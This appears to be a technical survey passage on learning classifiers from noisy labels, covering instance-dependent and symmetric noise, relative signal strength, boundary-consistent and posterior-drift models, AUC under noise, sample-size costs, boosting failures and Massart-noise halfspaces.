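Another substitute is an anchor point, an input whose true label is certain. As Im and Grigas describe, many methods for class-conditional noise use anchor points to estimate the rates. An anchor for class 1 has a noisy posterior of 1 − ρ1, and an anchor for class 0 has a noisy posterior of ρ0. These are the highest and lowest values that η̃ can take, so a learner who knows only that both anchors exist can put the cutoff halfway between the two extremes. If η̃ runs from 0.2 to 0.9, the cutoff is 0.55. Without the assumption that both anchors exist, the same range could come from perfect labels, and the cutoff would then be 0.5.

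### An error that more data cannot remove

Anchor points no longer work once the flip rates can also vary with the input, because we then can't infer anything about the rates at one input from the rates at another. Im and Grigas prove this by constructing two cases with the same noisy labels but different best decisions.

Each world has three inputs, a, b and c. The true label is always 1 at a and always 0 at c, so both worlds have anchor points. The worlds differ only at b. Let the two flip rates sum to at most 0.4 at every input. Their construction then gives:

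| At input b | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Clean posterior η | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Flip rate of true 1s | 0.20 | 0 |
| Flip rate of true 0s | 0 | 0.20 |
| Noisy posterior η̃ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best answer | 1 | 0 |

The noisy labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner cannot tell which world it is in, however many labels it sees. Predicting 1 at b is wrong in the second world, and predicting 0 is wrong in the first. Either mistake adds 0.25 to the excess risk at b, so guessing adds 0.125 on average.

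Im and Grigas derive their lower bound on the excess risk from this construction. For every learning method and every sample size, there is a problem whose two flip rates sum to at most ρ at every input and on which the expected excess risk is at least ρ/16. For ρ = 0.4, that is 2.5 percentage points. The bound holds even when the clean distribution has anchor points and few inputs lie close to the boundary, two assumptions that usually make learning easier.

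The theorem concerns the worst case, and a particular labeller may do no such damage. A bound on the flip rates also identifies which inputs are at risk. If neither flip rate exceeds r, with r below 1/2, the noisy posterior η̃ is at most (1 + r)/2 for an input whose best answer is 0, and at least (1 − r)/2 for one whose best answer is 1. With r = 20%, noisy labels therefore determine the best answer wherever η̃ is above 0.6 or below 0.4. With r = 5%, only inputs with η̃ between 0.475 and 0.525 remain in doubt.

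### Measuring what survives with more than two classes

With more than two classes, the noisy labels can preserve the top class's lead over one rival and destroy its lead over another. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, capture this with a quantity that they call relative signal strength. Let ηᵢ(x) and η̃ᵢ(x) be the probabilities that the clean and noisy labels of input x are class i. Relative signal strength is

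M(x) = min over classes j of [maxᵢ η̃ᵢ(x) − η̃ⱼ(x)] / [maxᵢ ηᵢ(x) − ηⱼ(x)],

where 0/0 counts as infinity. For each rival j, the fraction compares the noisy lead over that rival with the clean lead, and the minimum picks out the rival against which the noise has done the most damage.

In one of their examples, the true label is certainly class 2, and the noisy posterior is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The lead over class 1 shrinks from 1 to 0.3 and the lead over class 3 from 1 to 0.5, so relative signal strength is the smaller ratio, 0.3. If the noise makes a wrong class the most likely one, that class has a noisy deficit of zero, so relative signal strength is zero. With two classes, the definition reduces to the noisy margin divided by the clean margin, or zero if the two have opposite signs. Instance-only noise with a flip rate below one half therefore gives 1 − 2ρ(x). Unequal flip rates can push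 relative signal strength above 1, as for the patients whose probability of being sick appeared to rise from 0.60 to 0.70.

Preserving the best answer is a different goal from preserving the probabilities. Zhu and colleagues compare two noisy versions of the clean posterior (0.05, 0.70, 0.25):

| Noisy posterior | Divergence from the clean posterior | Relative signal strength |
|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.70, 0.05) | 0.32 | 0.69 |
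| (0.10, 0.60, 0.30) | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The first version gets the probabilities of classes 1 and 3 badly wrong by swapping them. The second is much closer to the truth overall, but the first preserves class 2's lead slightly better.

### Which noise is safe for every class

Zhu and colleagues call a problem immune to label noise if the most likely clean label is also the most likely noisy label at every input. Whether a problem is immune depends on the noise matrix at each input. The entry in row i and column j of this matrix is the probability that the labeller writes j when the true label is i.

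Their Theorem 4 covers problems in which the input always determines the true label. Such a problem is immune exactly when every noise matrix is diagonally dominant, by which they mean that each diagonal entry is the largest in its row. (In linear algebra the term usually has a stricter meaning.) This is because, if the true class is certainly i, the noisy posterior is row i of the matrix, so the most likely noisy label is correct when the diagonal entry is the largest. The labeller can therefore be wrong more than half the time. With four classes, for example, the most likely noisy label is still correct if the labeller is right 30% of the time and gives the three wrong answers 25%, 25% and 20% of the time.

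Diagonal dominance protects the best decision much less when the true label is uncertain. One example is a clean posterior of (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) under three kinds of noise. In all three, the noise matrix is diagonally dominant and no class loses more than 40% of its labels.

| Noise | Noisy posterior | Most likely label | Relative signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of class 1 relabelled as class 2 | (0.24, 0.51, 0.25) | Class 2 | 0 |
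| 40% of each class relabelled as the next (1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 1) | (0.34, 0.37, 0.29) | Class 2 | 0 |
| 40% of each class relabelled, split evenly between the other two | (0.36, 0.34, 0.30) | Class 1 | 0.4 |

In the first row, class 1 falls from most likely to least likely, but a flip rate far below 40% would also change which class is most likely. Each relabelled case moves one label from class 1 to class 2, so class 2 overtakes class 1 once more than 6.25% of class 1 is relabelled, or more than 2.5% of all the labels at that input.

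The last row shows symmetric noise, in which every class has the same error rate and errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. Zhu and colleagues prove in Theorem 5 that this is the only noise that preserves the most likely label for every possible clean posterior. The error rate may differ from input to input, but it must stay below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes.

To see why symmetric noise is safe, let e(x) be the probability of each particular wrong label. Then

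η̃ᵢ(x) = (1 − K e(x)) ηᵢ(x) + e(x).

Every class's probability goes through the same increasing function, so the classes keep their order.

To prove that no other noise is safe, first suppose that all K classes are equally likely. They must remain tied after the noise, so all K labels must be equally common overall. If instead one class has probability zero and the other K − 1 are equally likely, those K − 1 must also remain tied. This requires the missing class's errors, when it does occur, to be spread evenly over the others. The same argument applies to every class, and together with the first condition it implies that all classes have the same error rate.

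Near ties create the same difficulty as exact ties, which may be rare. If noise favours one class even slightly, some clean posterior is close enough to a tie for the noise to change which class is more likely. With two classes, noise is symmetric when the two flip rates at each input are equal. Instance-only noise with a flip rate below one half is therefore both necessary and sufficient to protect the best decision for every clean distribution. A particular distribution may tolerate much more noise if few of its inputs are near a tie.

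Knowing that the classes are equally common makes the best decision identifiable with two classes, but not with more. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* proves this by permuting the names of three classes and permuting the noise matrix to match, which leaves the noisy data unchanged. The permuted matrix describes a labeller who usually gives certain classes the wrong name. Ruling out such a labeller is reasonable but not enough, as the second row of the table shows. A noisy posterior of (0.34, 0.37, 0.29) could come from perfect labels, which would make class 2 the best answer, or from a labeller who relabels 40% of each class as the next, which would make it class 1. Both labellers give each class its correct name more often than any other, and both leave balanced classes balanced.

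### Tipping points

When the true label is certain, symmetric noise with K classes and a total error rate of ε produces the correct label with probability 1 − ε and each wrong label with probability ε/(K − 1). The correct label is the most common as long as ε is below (K − 1)/K. This threshold is one half for two classes, two thirds for three and 90% for ten. At an error rate of 80% with ten classes, the correct label still appears 20% of the time, against about 9% for each wrong one.

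Zhu and colleagues tested the prediction in 2024 on two ten-class image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They replaced a growing share of the training labels with random wrong ones and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images. They trained a small neural network for MNIST and, for CIFAR-10, a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels.

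| Wrong training labels | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 98.0% | 99.1% |
| 80% | 91.3% | 95.5% |
| 85% | 84.9% | 76.9% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 10.1% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

At a 90% flip rate, the labels carry no information and accuracy is close to the 10% expected from guessing. Above 90%, the correct label is the least common one, so the classifier learns to predict other labels. Accuracy can decline even below 90% because the theory assumes unlimited data. At 85%, the correct label is only slightly more common than each of the others, and a finite sample can easily obscure the difference.

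The 90% figure depends on the errors being spread over all nine wrong classes. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* considers labellers who confuse each class with only s others. If the errors are split evenly, each of those s labels has probability ε/s, and the tipping point for inputs whose true label is certain is s/(s + 1). If each class is confused with only one other, as when people mistake a species for its closest relative, the tipping point is one half no matter how many classes there are.

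The paper's 2022 experiments on CIFAR-10 followed this pattern. One method tested, CleanLab, removes suspicious examples before training. With 40% of labels wrong, its accuracy was 83.4% when each class was usually confused with one other class and 86.7% when it was confused with five. With 60% wrong, accuracy was 21.7% with one confusion and 81.7% with five. That noise rate is above the tipping point for one confusion, 50%, but below the tipping point for five, 83%.

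For uncertain inputs, the formula s/(s + 1) can overstate the tolerable flip rate. With the posterior (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), the most likely label changes once more than 25% of each class is relabelled as the next, although the limit from the formula is 50%.

### Where in the input space errors do the most harm

The same paper also compares noise concentrated near the true class boundaries with noise concentrated far from them, on inputs that clearly belong to one class. The second kind gives those inputs the most plausible wrong label. In experiments on synthetic data with up to ten overlapping classes, errors far from the boundaries reduced accuracy markedly even when only 10% or 20% of all labels were wrong, well below the tipping points for noise that ignores the input. These errors created new boundaries inside regions that belonged to a single class.

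This is consistent with the condition of Cannings and colleagues, which is easiest to violate near the boundary, because reversing the best answer there adds little excess risk. At an input with η above 1/2, the noise reverses the best answer by changing just over η − 1/2 of the labels from 1 to 0, which adds 2η − 1 to the excess risk at that input. The added risk is about twice the share of altered labels, whether η is 0.51 or 1.

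The effect on the best decision depends on which class loses a larger share of its labels. In the paper's near-boundary noise, the class that is less likely at a given input loses more, which cannot change the best decision. In the far-from-boundary noise, the likelier class loses more, so the errors push against the correct decision.

The effect was weaker on real images, where the paper used visual similarity to approximate distance from the boundary. For an untreated network on CIFAR-10, with 40% of labels wrong and errors spread over five classes, accuracy was 66.9% when the noise depended only on the class and 63.7% when it targeted images far from the boundary. When each class had one usual wrong label, accuracy was slightly higher with the targeted noise, at 59.9% compared with 58.9%.

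## What more survives when the flip rate depends only on the true label probability?

Under instance-only noise, two inputs with the same clean posterior can have different flip rates, and so different noisy posteriors. This is how a ranking can reverse while every best decision survives. Posterior-dependent noise rules it out, because the flip rate is a function f of the clean posterior: ρ(x) = f(η(x)). If both true labels have the same flip rate, the noisy posterior becomes

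η̃(x) = g(η(x)), where g(η) = η + f(η)(1 − 2η).

Inputs with equal clean posteriors now have equal noisy ones. If g is also strictly increasing, the noisy posterior ranks all inputs in the same order as the clean one.

The learner then knows η up to an unknown increasing transformation. Each level set of η̃ is also a level set of η, but the learner cannot tell what value η takes there, except on the decision boundary, because g(1/2) = 1/2 whatever f is. Suppose three groups of inputs have noisy posteriors of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Their clean posteriors could be any three increasing values up to 1, as long as none is below the group's noisy posterior. For example, they could be 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, or 0.6, 0.7 and 1, or 0.9, 0.95 and 1.

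### Errors on unclear cases and errors on clear ones

Let u = |2η − 1| be the gap between the probabilities of the two true labels. It is 0 at the decision boundary and 1 where the true label is certain. Noise shrinks the gap to u(1 − 2f), so the ranking survives if this product increases with u.

One labeller has flip rate f = 0.4(1 − u), so it errs 40% of the time at the boundary and never when the true label is certain. Another has f = 0.45u, so it never errs at the boundary and errs 45% of the time when the true label is certain.

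| Clean posterior | Lead u | First labeller's flip rate | Noisy posterior | Second labeller's flip rate | Noisy posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 36% | 0.514 | 4.5% | 0.546 |
| 0.65 | 0.3 | 28% | 0.566 | 13.5% | 0.610 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 20% | 0.650 | 22.5% | 0.638 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 4% | 0.914 | 40.5% | 0.586 |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 0% | 1.000 | 45% | 0.550 |

The first labeller's noisy lead is u(0.2 + 0.8u), which rises with u, so the ranking is preserved. The second labeller's noisy lead is u(1 − 0.9u), which rises until u = 5/9 and then falls, so the ranking is not preserved. Its noisy posterior peaks at about 0.64, where η is about 0.78. An answer with η = 1 has a noisy posterior of 0.55, the same as an answer with η of about 0.556. Both labellers preserve the decision boundary because their flip rates stay below one half.

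The ranking can survive even when errors grow with certainty. If f = cu, the noisy lead is u(1 − 2cu), which increases up to u = 1 as long as c is at most 0.25.

If the flip rate never rises as the true label becomes more certain, the noisy posterior determines slightly more than the order of the clean posteriors. The noise shrinks large leads proportionally no more than small ones, so if one noisy lead is twice another on the same side of the boundary, the clean lead is at most twice as large. This excludes clean posteriors of 0.6, 0.7 and 1 for the three groups above, since they would require flip rates of 0%, 0% and 20%. It allows 0.9, 0.95 and 1, with flip rates of 37.5%, 27.8% and 20%.

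### The boundary-consistent conditions

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2018), in *Learning from binary labels with instance-dependent noise*, prove that the order survives under a more general model, in which the two flip rates may differ. They call it boundary-consistent noise. Both flip rates depend on the input through a score s(x), and they sum to less than 1 at every input. The model has three further conditions:

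1. The score agrees with the clean posterior: if η(x) < η(x′), then s(x) < s(x′).
2. Neither flip rate falls as the score climbs towards the decision boundary, and neither rises beyond it.
3. The difference ρ1 − ρ0 never rises as the score rises.

The score is useful when the true label is certain, because noise that depends on η alone then gives every flawed proof the same flip rate. A score can also record how far a proof is from the borderline, so a noise model based on it can allow for judges missing subtle gaps more often than blatant errors.

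The third condition means that as label 1 becomes more likely, the labeller must not become harsher on true 1s relative to true 0s. It holds if the two flip rates are equal or constant. Menon and colleagues gave a counterexample in 2016 to show why the condition is needed. In a numerical version, a judge passes 40% of flawed proofs in the region where proofs are at least as likely to be flawed as valid, and makes no other errors. A 0.4 probability that a proof is valid becomes 0.64 under the judge's labels, while 0.6 stays at 0.6, so their order reverses. If the judge instead rejects 40% of the valid proofs in that region and passes no flawed ones, 0.4 becomes 0.24 and the order stays the same.

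Under the three conditions, η(x) < η(x′) implies η̃(x) < η̃(x′). The proof is short when the flip rates are equal and f is a differentiable function of η. The slope of g is

g′(η) = 1 − 2f(η) + f′(η)(1 − 2η).

Since f is below one half, 1 − 2f(η) is positive. Both f′(η) and 1 − 2η are at least zero below the boundary and at most zero above it, so their product is never negative. Therefore g always increases with η.

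The theorem does not guarantee that the Bayes decision stays the same under noise. Class-conditional noise meets all three conditions but can still move the decision boundary. However, if the two flip rates are equal at inputs where η = 1/2, the noisy posterior at those inputs is also 1/2. All other inputs then stay on the correct side of 1/2, because the noise preserves the ordering of inputs by η.

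### What the theorem says about AUC

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen example with true label 1 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen example with true label 0. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, counts a tie as half, so a score that carries no information has an AUC of 1/2.

When noise preserves the order, the noisy posterior has the highest possible AUC on clean labels as well as noisy ones. Menon and colleagues also cover scores that are only nearly the best. Call the gap between a score's AUC and the best possible AUC its shortfall. Let π and π̃ be the shares of 1s among the clean and noisy labels, and let R be the largest value of ρ1(x) + ρ0(x). Then

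clean shortfall ≤ [π̃(1 − π̃) / (π(1 − π))] × noisy shortfall / (1 − R).

Suppose 10% of the true labels are 1s and the labeller flips 20% of each class. Then 26% of the noisy labels are 1s and R is 0.4. If a score's AUC on noisy labels is 0.01 below the best possible, its AUC on clean labels is at most 0.036 below the best possible.

The best ranking stays the same, but its measured quality changes. For example, suppose all true labels are certain, half of them are 1s, and the labeller flips 20% of each class. A perfect ranking then has an AUC of 1 on clean labels but only 0.8 on noisy ones.

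With the second labeller, maximising AUC on noisy labels can select the wrong ranking. For example, if half the inputs have η = 0.75 and the other half have η = 1, the correct ranking has an AUC of 0.79 on clean labels but 0.45 on this labeller's labels. The reverse ranking has an AUC of 0.21 on clean labels and 0.55 on this labeller's labels.

### Comparison with class-conditional noise

Class-conditional noise also preserves the ranking, because η̃ is an increasing linear function of η whenever the two flip rates sum to less than 1. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) uses this to optimize the clean AUC by training on noisy labels.

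| Noise | Best decision | Ranking | What η̃ reveals about η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional, rates summing to less than 1 | Can change | Survives | η up to an unknown linear transformation |
| Instance-only, below one half | Survives | Can reverse on either side of the boundary | A minimum lead at each input |
| Posterior-dependent, equal rates below one half, g increasing | Survives | Survives | η up to an unknown increasing transformation that leaves 1/2 in place |

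The linear transformation under class-conditional noise preserves relative distances. If three inputs have noisy posteriors of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, the second gap is twice the first, and the same is true of their clean posteriors. An arbitrary increasing transformation preserves only the order. Knowing the overall share of true 1s would not identify the transformation either, because many transformations can produce the same share, as Tasche points out.

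### From handwritten digits to a noise model

The idea that labellers err most near the boundary is older than the theorem. Bylander (1997), in *Learning Probabilistically Consistent Linear Threshold Functions*, studied two classes separated by a flat boundary. In his model, as Menon and colleagues describe it, the flip rate depends only on an input's distance from the boundary and never increases as that distance grows.

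*Modelling Class Noise with Symmetric and Asymmetric Distributions* (Du and Cai, 2015) introduced the name "boundary-conditional" noise. Du and Cai argued that people label legible handwritten digits correctly and make their mistakes on the ambiguous ones. Their model also assumes a flat boundary that fully determines the true label, but allows different error rates on the two sides. Menon and colleagues dropped both assumptions, allowing a curved boundary and true labels that the input does not fully determine.

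Du and Cai checked the assumption on 100 news headlines. Ten crowd workers had rated the emotional tone of each headline from −100 to 100, and experts had supplied reference ratings. Du and Cai counted a worker as wrong when the sign of the rating differed from the experts', and found that errors peaked for headlines the experts rated near 0. This supports the assumption, but the scoring probably exaggerates the peak. A rating of 0 counted as a third, neutral label, so a worker who rated a neutral headline even slightly positive was counted as wrong.

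Du and Cai also show how little the noisy posterior reveals about η. In logistic regression, a standard model, the probability of label 1 rises along an S-shaped curve as an input moves across the boundary. They point out that the same curve can describe labelling errors on cases whose true label is certain. Both explanations fit the whole curve, so they give the same ranking of noisy posteriors.

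### When difficulty does not explain the errors

Posterior-dependent noise is plausible when the feature that makes the true label uncertain also confuses the labeller, as with a smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Similarly, someone comparing two AI responses may err most when the responses are almost equally good.

The model fails for questions that are clear to an expert but misleading to the labeller. Suppose experts are certain that an answer is correct, but a common misconception makes the labeller reject it 40% of the time. The answer's noisy posterior is then 0.60, which is lower than the 0.66 for a truly uncertain answer with η = 0.7 and a flip rate of 10%.

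If every true label is certain, differences in the noisy posterior among the true 1s reflect only how hard those cases are for the labeller.

Flip rates can also depend on who the patient is. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) applies boundary-consistent noise to biased clinical labels. Suppose a hospital records untested patients as healthy. If doctors test patients at a rate that rises with their chance of being sick, the recorded labels still rank patients correctly by risk. But suppose patients in one group have a 30% chance of being sick and doctors test 90% of them, while patients in another have a 40% chance and doctors test only half. If the tests are accurate, the hospital records 27% of the first group as sick and 20% of the second, so the group at greater risk ranks lower.

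### Dropping the flip rates

Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, doubts that human annotators' flip rates stay below one half. He expects the flip rate of true 1s to approach 1 as η approaches 0. For example, if 99% of patients with certain test results are healthy, a doctor who sees only those results will call nearly all of them healthy, including most of the 1% who are sick.

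In the extreme case, the labeller knows nothing about the patient beyond x. The label is then independent of the truth among patients with the same x, so ρ1 = 1 − η̃ and ρ0 = η̃. The two rates sum to 1, so the theorems of Menon and colleagues do not apply. The labeller may still say "sick" more often for test results that make sickness more likely, which would preserve the ranking.

Scott's posterior drift model therefore constrains the posteriors directly, requiring only that η̃ = φ(η) for some strictly increasing function φ. It includes class-conditional noise, and also boundary-consistent noise if inputs with equal clean posteriors have equal noisy posteriors. It also allows labellers to exaggerate. For example, doctors might call 95% of patients sick when 70% are, which equal flip rates below one half could not produce.

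Under posterior drift, an overseer who can inspect only a fixed number of transcripts can still choose the best ones to inspect. Suppose label 1 means that an AI agent's work is faulty, and the overseer has time to inspect 100 of 1,000 transcripts. Choosing the 100 with the highest clean posteriors catches the most faults on average, and under posterior drift these are also the 100 with the highest noisy posteriors. Scott proves that a learner can find this selection without knowing φ. But the overseer cannot tell from the noisy posteriors how many faults to expect. If the first labeller in the table had supplied the labels and all 100 transcripts had a clean posterior of 0.75, an overseer who treated the noisy posteriors as fault probabilities would expect 65 faults and find about 75.

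*Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (Wang and Qiao, 2025) extends the model to several classes by giving each class its own increasing function. This preserves the ranking of inputs by each class's probability, but the most likely class for a given input can change. Suppose a labeller ignores 30% of cases, writing class 2 for two thirds of them and class 3 for the rest. True label probabilities of (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) become (0.28, 0.445, 0.275), so class 2 replaces class 1 as the most likely class.

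Even with two classes, ranking inputs by η differs from ranking decisions by how likely they are to be wrong. Suppose the flip rate is 35% wherever η is below 1/2 and 10% wherever it is above. The noisy posterior still rises with η, and the boundary stays in place. An input with η = 0.8 gets a noisy posterior of 0.74, and one with η = 0.1 gets 0.38. The best decision is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, with true error probabilities of 20% and 10%. Computed from the noisy posterior, these probabilities are 26% and 38%, so an overseer who relies on it and can check only one decision would check the second, even though the first is more likely to be wrong. The ranking of decisions by error probability is sure to survive if the flip rate depends only on the lead u, in the same way on both sides of the boundary, and the noisy lead rises with u.

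## How is the boundary learned from noisy labels, and at what cost?

The results so far assume that the learner knows the noisy posterior exactly, but a real learner has only a finite set of noisy labels. The simplest way to use them is to ignore the noise and pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. This is empirical risk minimisation, and it finds the clean boundary under some kinds of noise.

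### Training as if the labels were clean

Under instance-only noise with flip rates below one half, the penalty for a wrong decision at x is 1 − 2ρ(x) times as large on noisy labels as on clean ones. If ρmax is the highest flip rate at any input, the noisy penalty is therefore at least 1 − 2ρmax times the clean one. Adding up over all inputs gives a bound that Menon and colleagues prove for every classifier:

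clean excess risk ≤ noisy excess risk / (1 − 2ρmax).

For example, if no flip rate exceeds 40% and a classifier comes within 1 percentage point of the best possible error on noisy labels, it is within 5 points of the best possible error on clean ones. Any method whose excess risk on noisy labels shrinks to zero as the data grow therefore also learns the clean boundary, without estimating the flip rates.

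Cannings and colleagues extend the bound to unequal flip rates that leave the best decision unchanged. The divisor then gains another factor, which accounts for how much of the shrunken lead the difference between the flip rates removes. If that difference never removes more than half of the shrunken lead, the bound at most doubles.

A few very noisy inputs can make these bounds useless. Suppose the flip rate is 49% on 1% of inputs and 10% on the rest. Menon and colleagues' bound then divides by 0.02, so a noisy excess risk of 1 point guarantees only that the clean excess risk is at most 50 points. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by splitting the inputs at a level κ of relative signal strength, the ratio of the noisy lead to the clean one. Inputs at or below κ add at most their share of the population to the clean excess risk, and the other inputs add at most the noisy excess risk divided by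 κ. With κ just under 0.8, the bound in the example falls from 50 points to 1 + 1/0.8 = 2.25 points.

They then ask how well any learner could do. Let ε be the share of inputs whose relative signal strength may be κ or lower, K the number of classes and n the number of noisy labels. For every learning method, there is a problem of this kind on which the expected clean excess risk is at least

(K − 1)ε/K + a term of order 1/(κ√n).

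For the learner that ignores the noise, the expected excess risk is never more than

ε + a term of order √V/(κ√n), up to logarithmic factors,

where V measures how flexible the available rules are. Both bounds have a part that more data cannot remove and a part that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With two classes and ε = 5%, the irremovable part is 2.5 points in the lower bound and 5 points in the upper one. The gap arises because the lower bound allows for a learner who knows which inputs have weak signal and guesses at random there.

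So ignoring the noise is nearly the best worst-case strategy for a learner who knows nothing more about it. A learner with extra knowledge can do better, for instance by moving the cutoff on the noisy posterior when the difference between the two flip rates is known.

The rate also depends on how relative signal strength is distributed across inputs. If the share of inputs with relative signal strength below κ is proportional to κ, Zhu and colleagues' bound on the removable part shrinks only as n^(-1/4). Halving the bound then takes 16 times as many labels instead of four times as many.

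### How many more labels it takes

Suppose η = 0.8 at some input, and a learner collects labels there and takes a majority vote. To be right with 95% probability, the vote needs about

n = 1.645² × η̃(1 − η̃) / (η̃ − 1/2)²

labels, by the normal approximation. Clean labels give 4.8, so about 5 are enough. At a flip rate of 40% the noisy posterior is 0.56, and the vote needs about 185.

| Flip rate | Noisy posterior | Labels needed |
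|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 9 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 18 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 44 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 185 |
| 45% | 0.53 | 749 |

Most of the increase comes from the smaller margin, which multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², or 25 at a flip rate of 40%. The rest comes from the greater variability of the noisy labels, which are closer to a coin toss.

The same factor appears when a learner chooses among whole rules. Diochnos gives a sample size at which the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels reliably has low error, assuming that one candidate is perfect and every label is equally likely to be flipped. With 1,000 candidates, a target error below 5% and a 95% chance of success, the formula gives about 13,000 labels if the flip rate is at most 10%, and about 212,000 if it may be as high as 40%.

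In practice inputs rarely repeat, so a learning algorithm has to use the labels of similar inputs. The nearest-neighbour classifier does this directly, by majority vote among the k closest training examples. Cannings and colleagues show that, for a fixed k, constant noise with flip rate ρ multiplies this classifier's variance by 1/(1 − 2ρ)² and doesn't change its bias, which is the error from treating neighbours as identical. Using more neighbours can therefore remove part of the added error. With five features and a 30% flip rate, the variance rises more than sixfold if k stays the same. By their formulas, the best k is 2.8 times as large as with clean labels, and the resulting excess risk is 2.3 times as high.

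Noisy labels can even be better than clean ones. Suppose 60% of a group of patients are sick, and their doctor tends to record what a case looks like. The doctor mislabels 10% of the sick patients and 65% of the healthy ones, so 80% of the labels are "sick". A majority vote on about 5 of these labels is then as reliable as a vote on about 65 patients' true conditions. Cannings and colleagues prove that nearest-neighbour classifiers benefit in the same way when labellers favour the more likely class strongly enough close to the boundary.

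### Why some learners never recover

Zhu and colleagues' upper bound assumes that the available rules include the best one for noisy labels and that the learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels in the training data. Many popular methods minimise something else, and some learn the wrong boundary however much data they get.

One example is linear discriminant analysis, which treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points, with the same shape for both classes. It uses the labels to estimate each cloud's centre and share of the cases, then draws the straight boundary that would be best for those clouds. Cannings and colleagues tested it on two such clouds, centred at −1 and 1 along the first of two features, with 90% of cases in class 0. They flipped 30% of the training labels at random.

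After the flips, 34% of cases carry the label 1, but only about a fifth of those are true 1s. The apparent centre of class 1 moves from 1 to −0.59. The method uses these distorted estimates without correcting them, so its boundary has the right direction but the wrong position. The Bayes classifier predicts class 1 when the first feature exceeds 1.10. With unlimited noisy data, Cannings and colleagues' formula puts the method's cutoff at 2.02, and its error rate is 8.6%, compared with the Bayes classifier's 7.0%. The method misses 84% of true 1s, while the Bayes classifier misses 54%.

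When the two classes are equally common, the distortions cancel by symmetry. Otherwise, the method finds the right boundary only at one distance between the clouds. In the same experiment, nearest neighbours and support vector machines, which fit flexible boundaries, approached the best error rate as the sample grew.

Boosting can fail far more badly. A boosting algorithm adds up weighted simple rules into a score and predicts 1 when the score is positive. AdaBoost, the best-known version, chooses weights that minimise an exponential loss, which is e^(−score) for an example labelled 1 and e^(score) for one labelled 0. Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that random label flips can make every method of this type fail. Their theorem, as restated in *The perils of being unhinged* (2021), covers any flip rate between 0 and 1/2 and any convex potential function, a family of losses that includes AdaBoost's.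 For each combination, there is a problem on which minimising the loss on noisy labels achieves no useful accuracy.

In a small example of this, each input has two features, and the score is a weighted sum of them. Half of all inputs have true label 1 and come in three kinds. The other half are their mirror images, with both features negated and true label 0.

| Kind of true 1 | Share of true 1s | Features | Score after training with 10% flips |
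|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | (1, 0) | 1.27 |
| B | 25% | (0.05, 0.25) | 0.57 |
| C | 50% | (0.05, −0.05) | −0.04 |

A rule that uses only the first feature classifies every input correctly. With clean labels, the learner can drive the loss towards zero by giving that feature an ever larger weight. When some labels are flipped, a large weight gives each mislabelled input of kind A a huge loss, so the weight stops at 1.27, which leaves B and C with scores close to zero. A weight of 2.01 on the second feature reduces the loss further by raising B's score a lot and lowering C's a little. This pushes C's score below zero, so the final rule is wrong on half of all inputs.

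The failure in Long and Servedio's theorem depends as much on restricting the learner to weighted sums as on the convex loss, though *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) quotes many papers that read the theorem as a fault of convex losses. If the learner could score each kind of input separately, the same loss on the same noisy labels would give every true 1 a score of about 1.10, and every prediction would be right. Support vector machines also use a convex loss, and they succeed in Cannings and colleagues' analysis because their boundary can curve. Changing the loss can also help. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in which a booster with a non-convex loss coped with randomly flipped labels.

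### Flat boundaries and computing time

Minimising disagreements avoids these failures, but it can take too long to compute. Theorists have studied this computational difficulty mainly for halfspaces, rules that classify an input by which side of a flat boundary it falls on. They usually assume that a halfspace determines the true label exactly and that the labels have Massart noise, which is instance-only noise whose flip rate is at most r, for some r below 1/2.

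A learner needs no more labels when the flip rate varies below the cap than when it stays at the cap. Diochnos presents Sloan's proof that the sample size for constant noise still suffices when an adversary may cancel any of the random flips. Each cancelled flip reduces the true rule's disagreements with the labels by one, and any other rule's by at most one.

Cancelled flips, however, make learning harder for an algorithm that has to finish in reasonable time. Sloan asked in 1988 whether any efficient algorithm could learn despite them. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* recounts that decades later, nobody knew an efficient method that guaranteed even 49% error when the cap was 1%. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, gave the first efficient algorithm that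 works for any distribution of inputs. Its error on noisy labels is at most r + ε, where the user can make ε as small as they like.

The best possible error on noisy labels is the average flip rate, which may be far below the cap. If the cap is 10% and the average is 1%, the algorithm's guarantee allows 10% disagreement with the noisy labels. A classifier with that much disagreement can give wrong answers on about 11% of inputs, while the true halfspace makes no mistakes. Under constant noise, the average equals the cap, so the guarantee matches the best possible error.

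A fast algorithm probably can't close the gap in general. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) shows that if Learning with Errors, a problem cryptographers rely on, is as hard as they believe, then no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error below some fixed fraction of r, even when the average flip rate is tiny.

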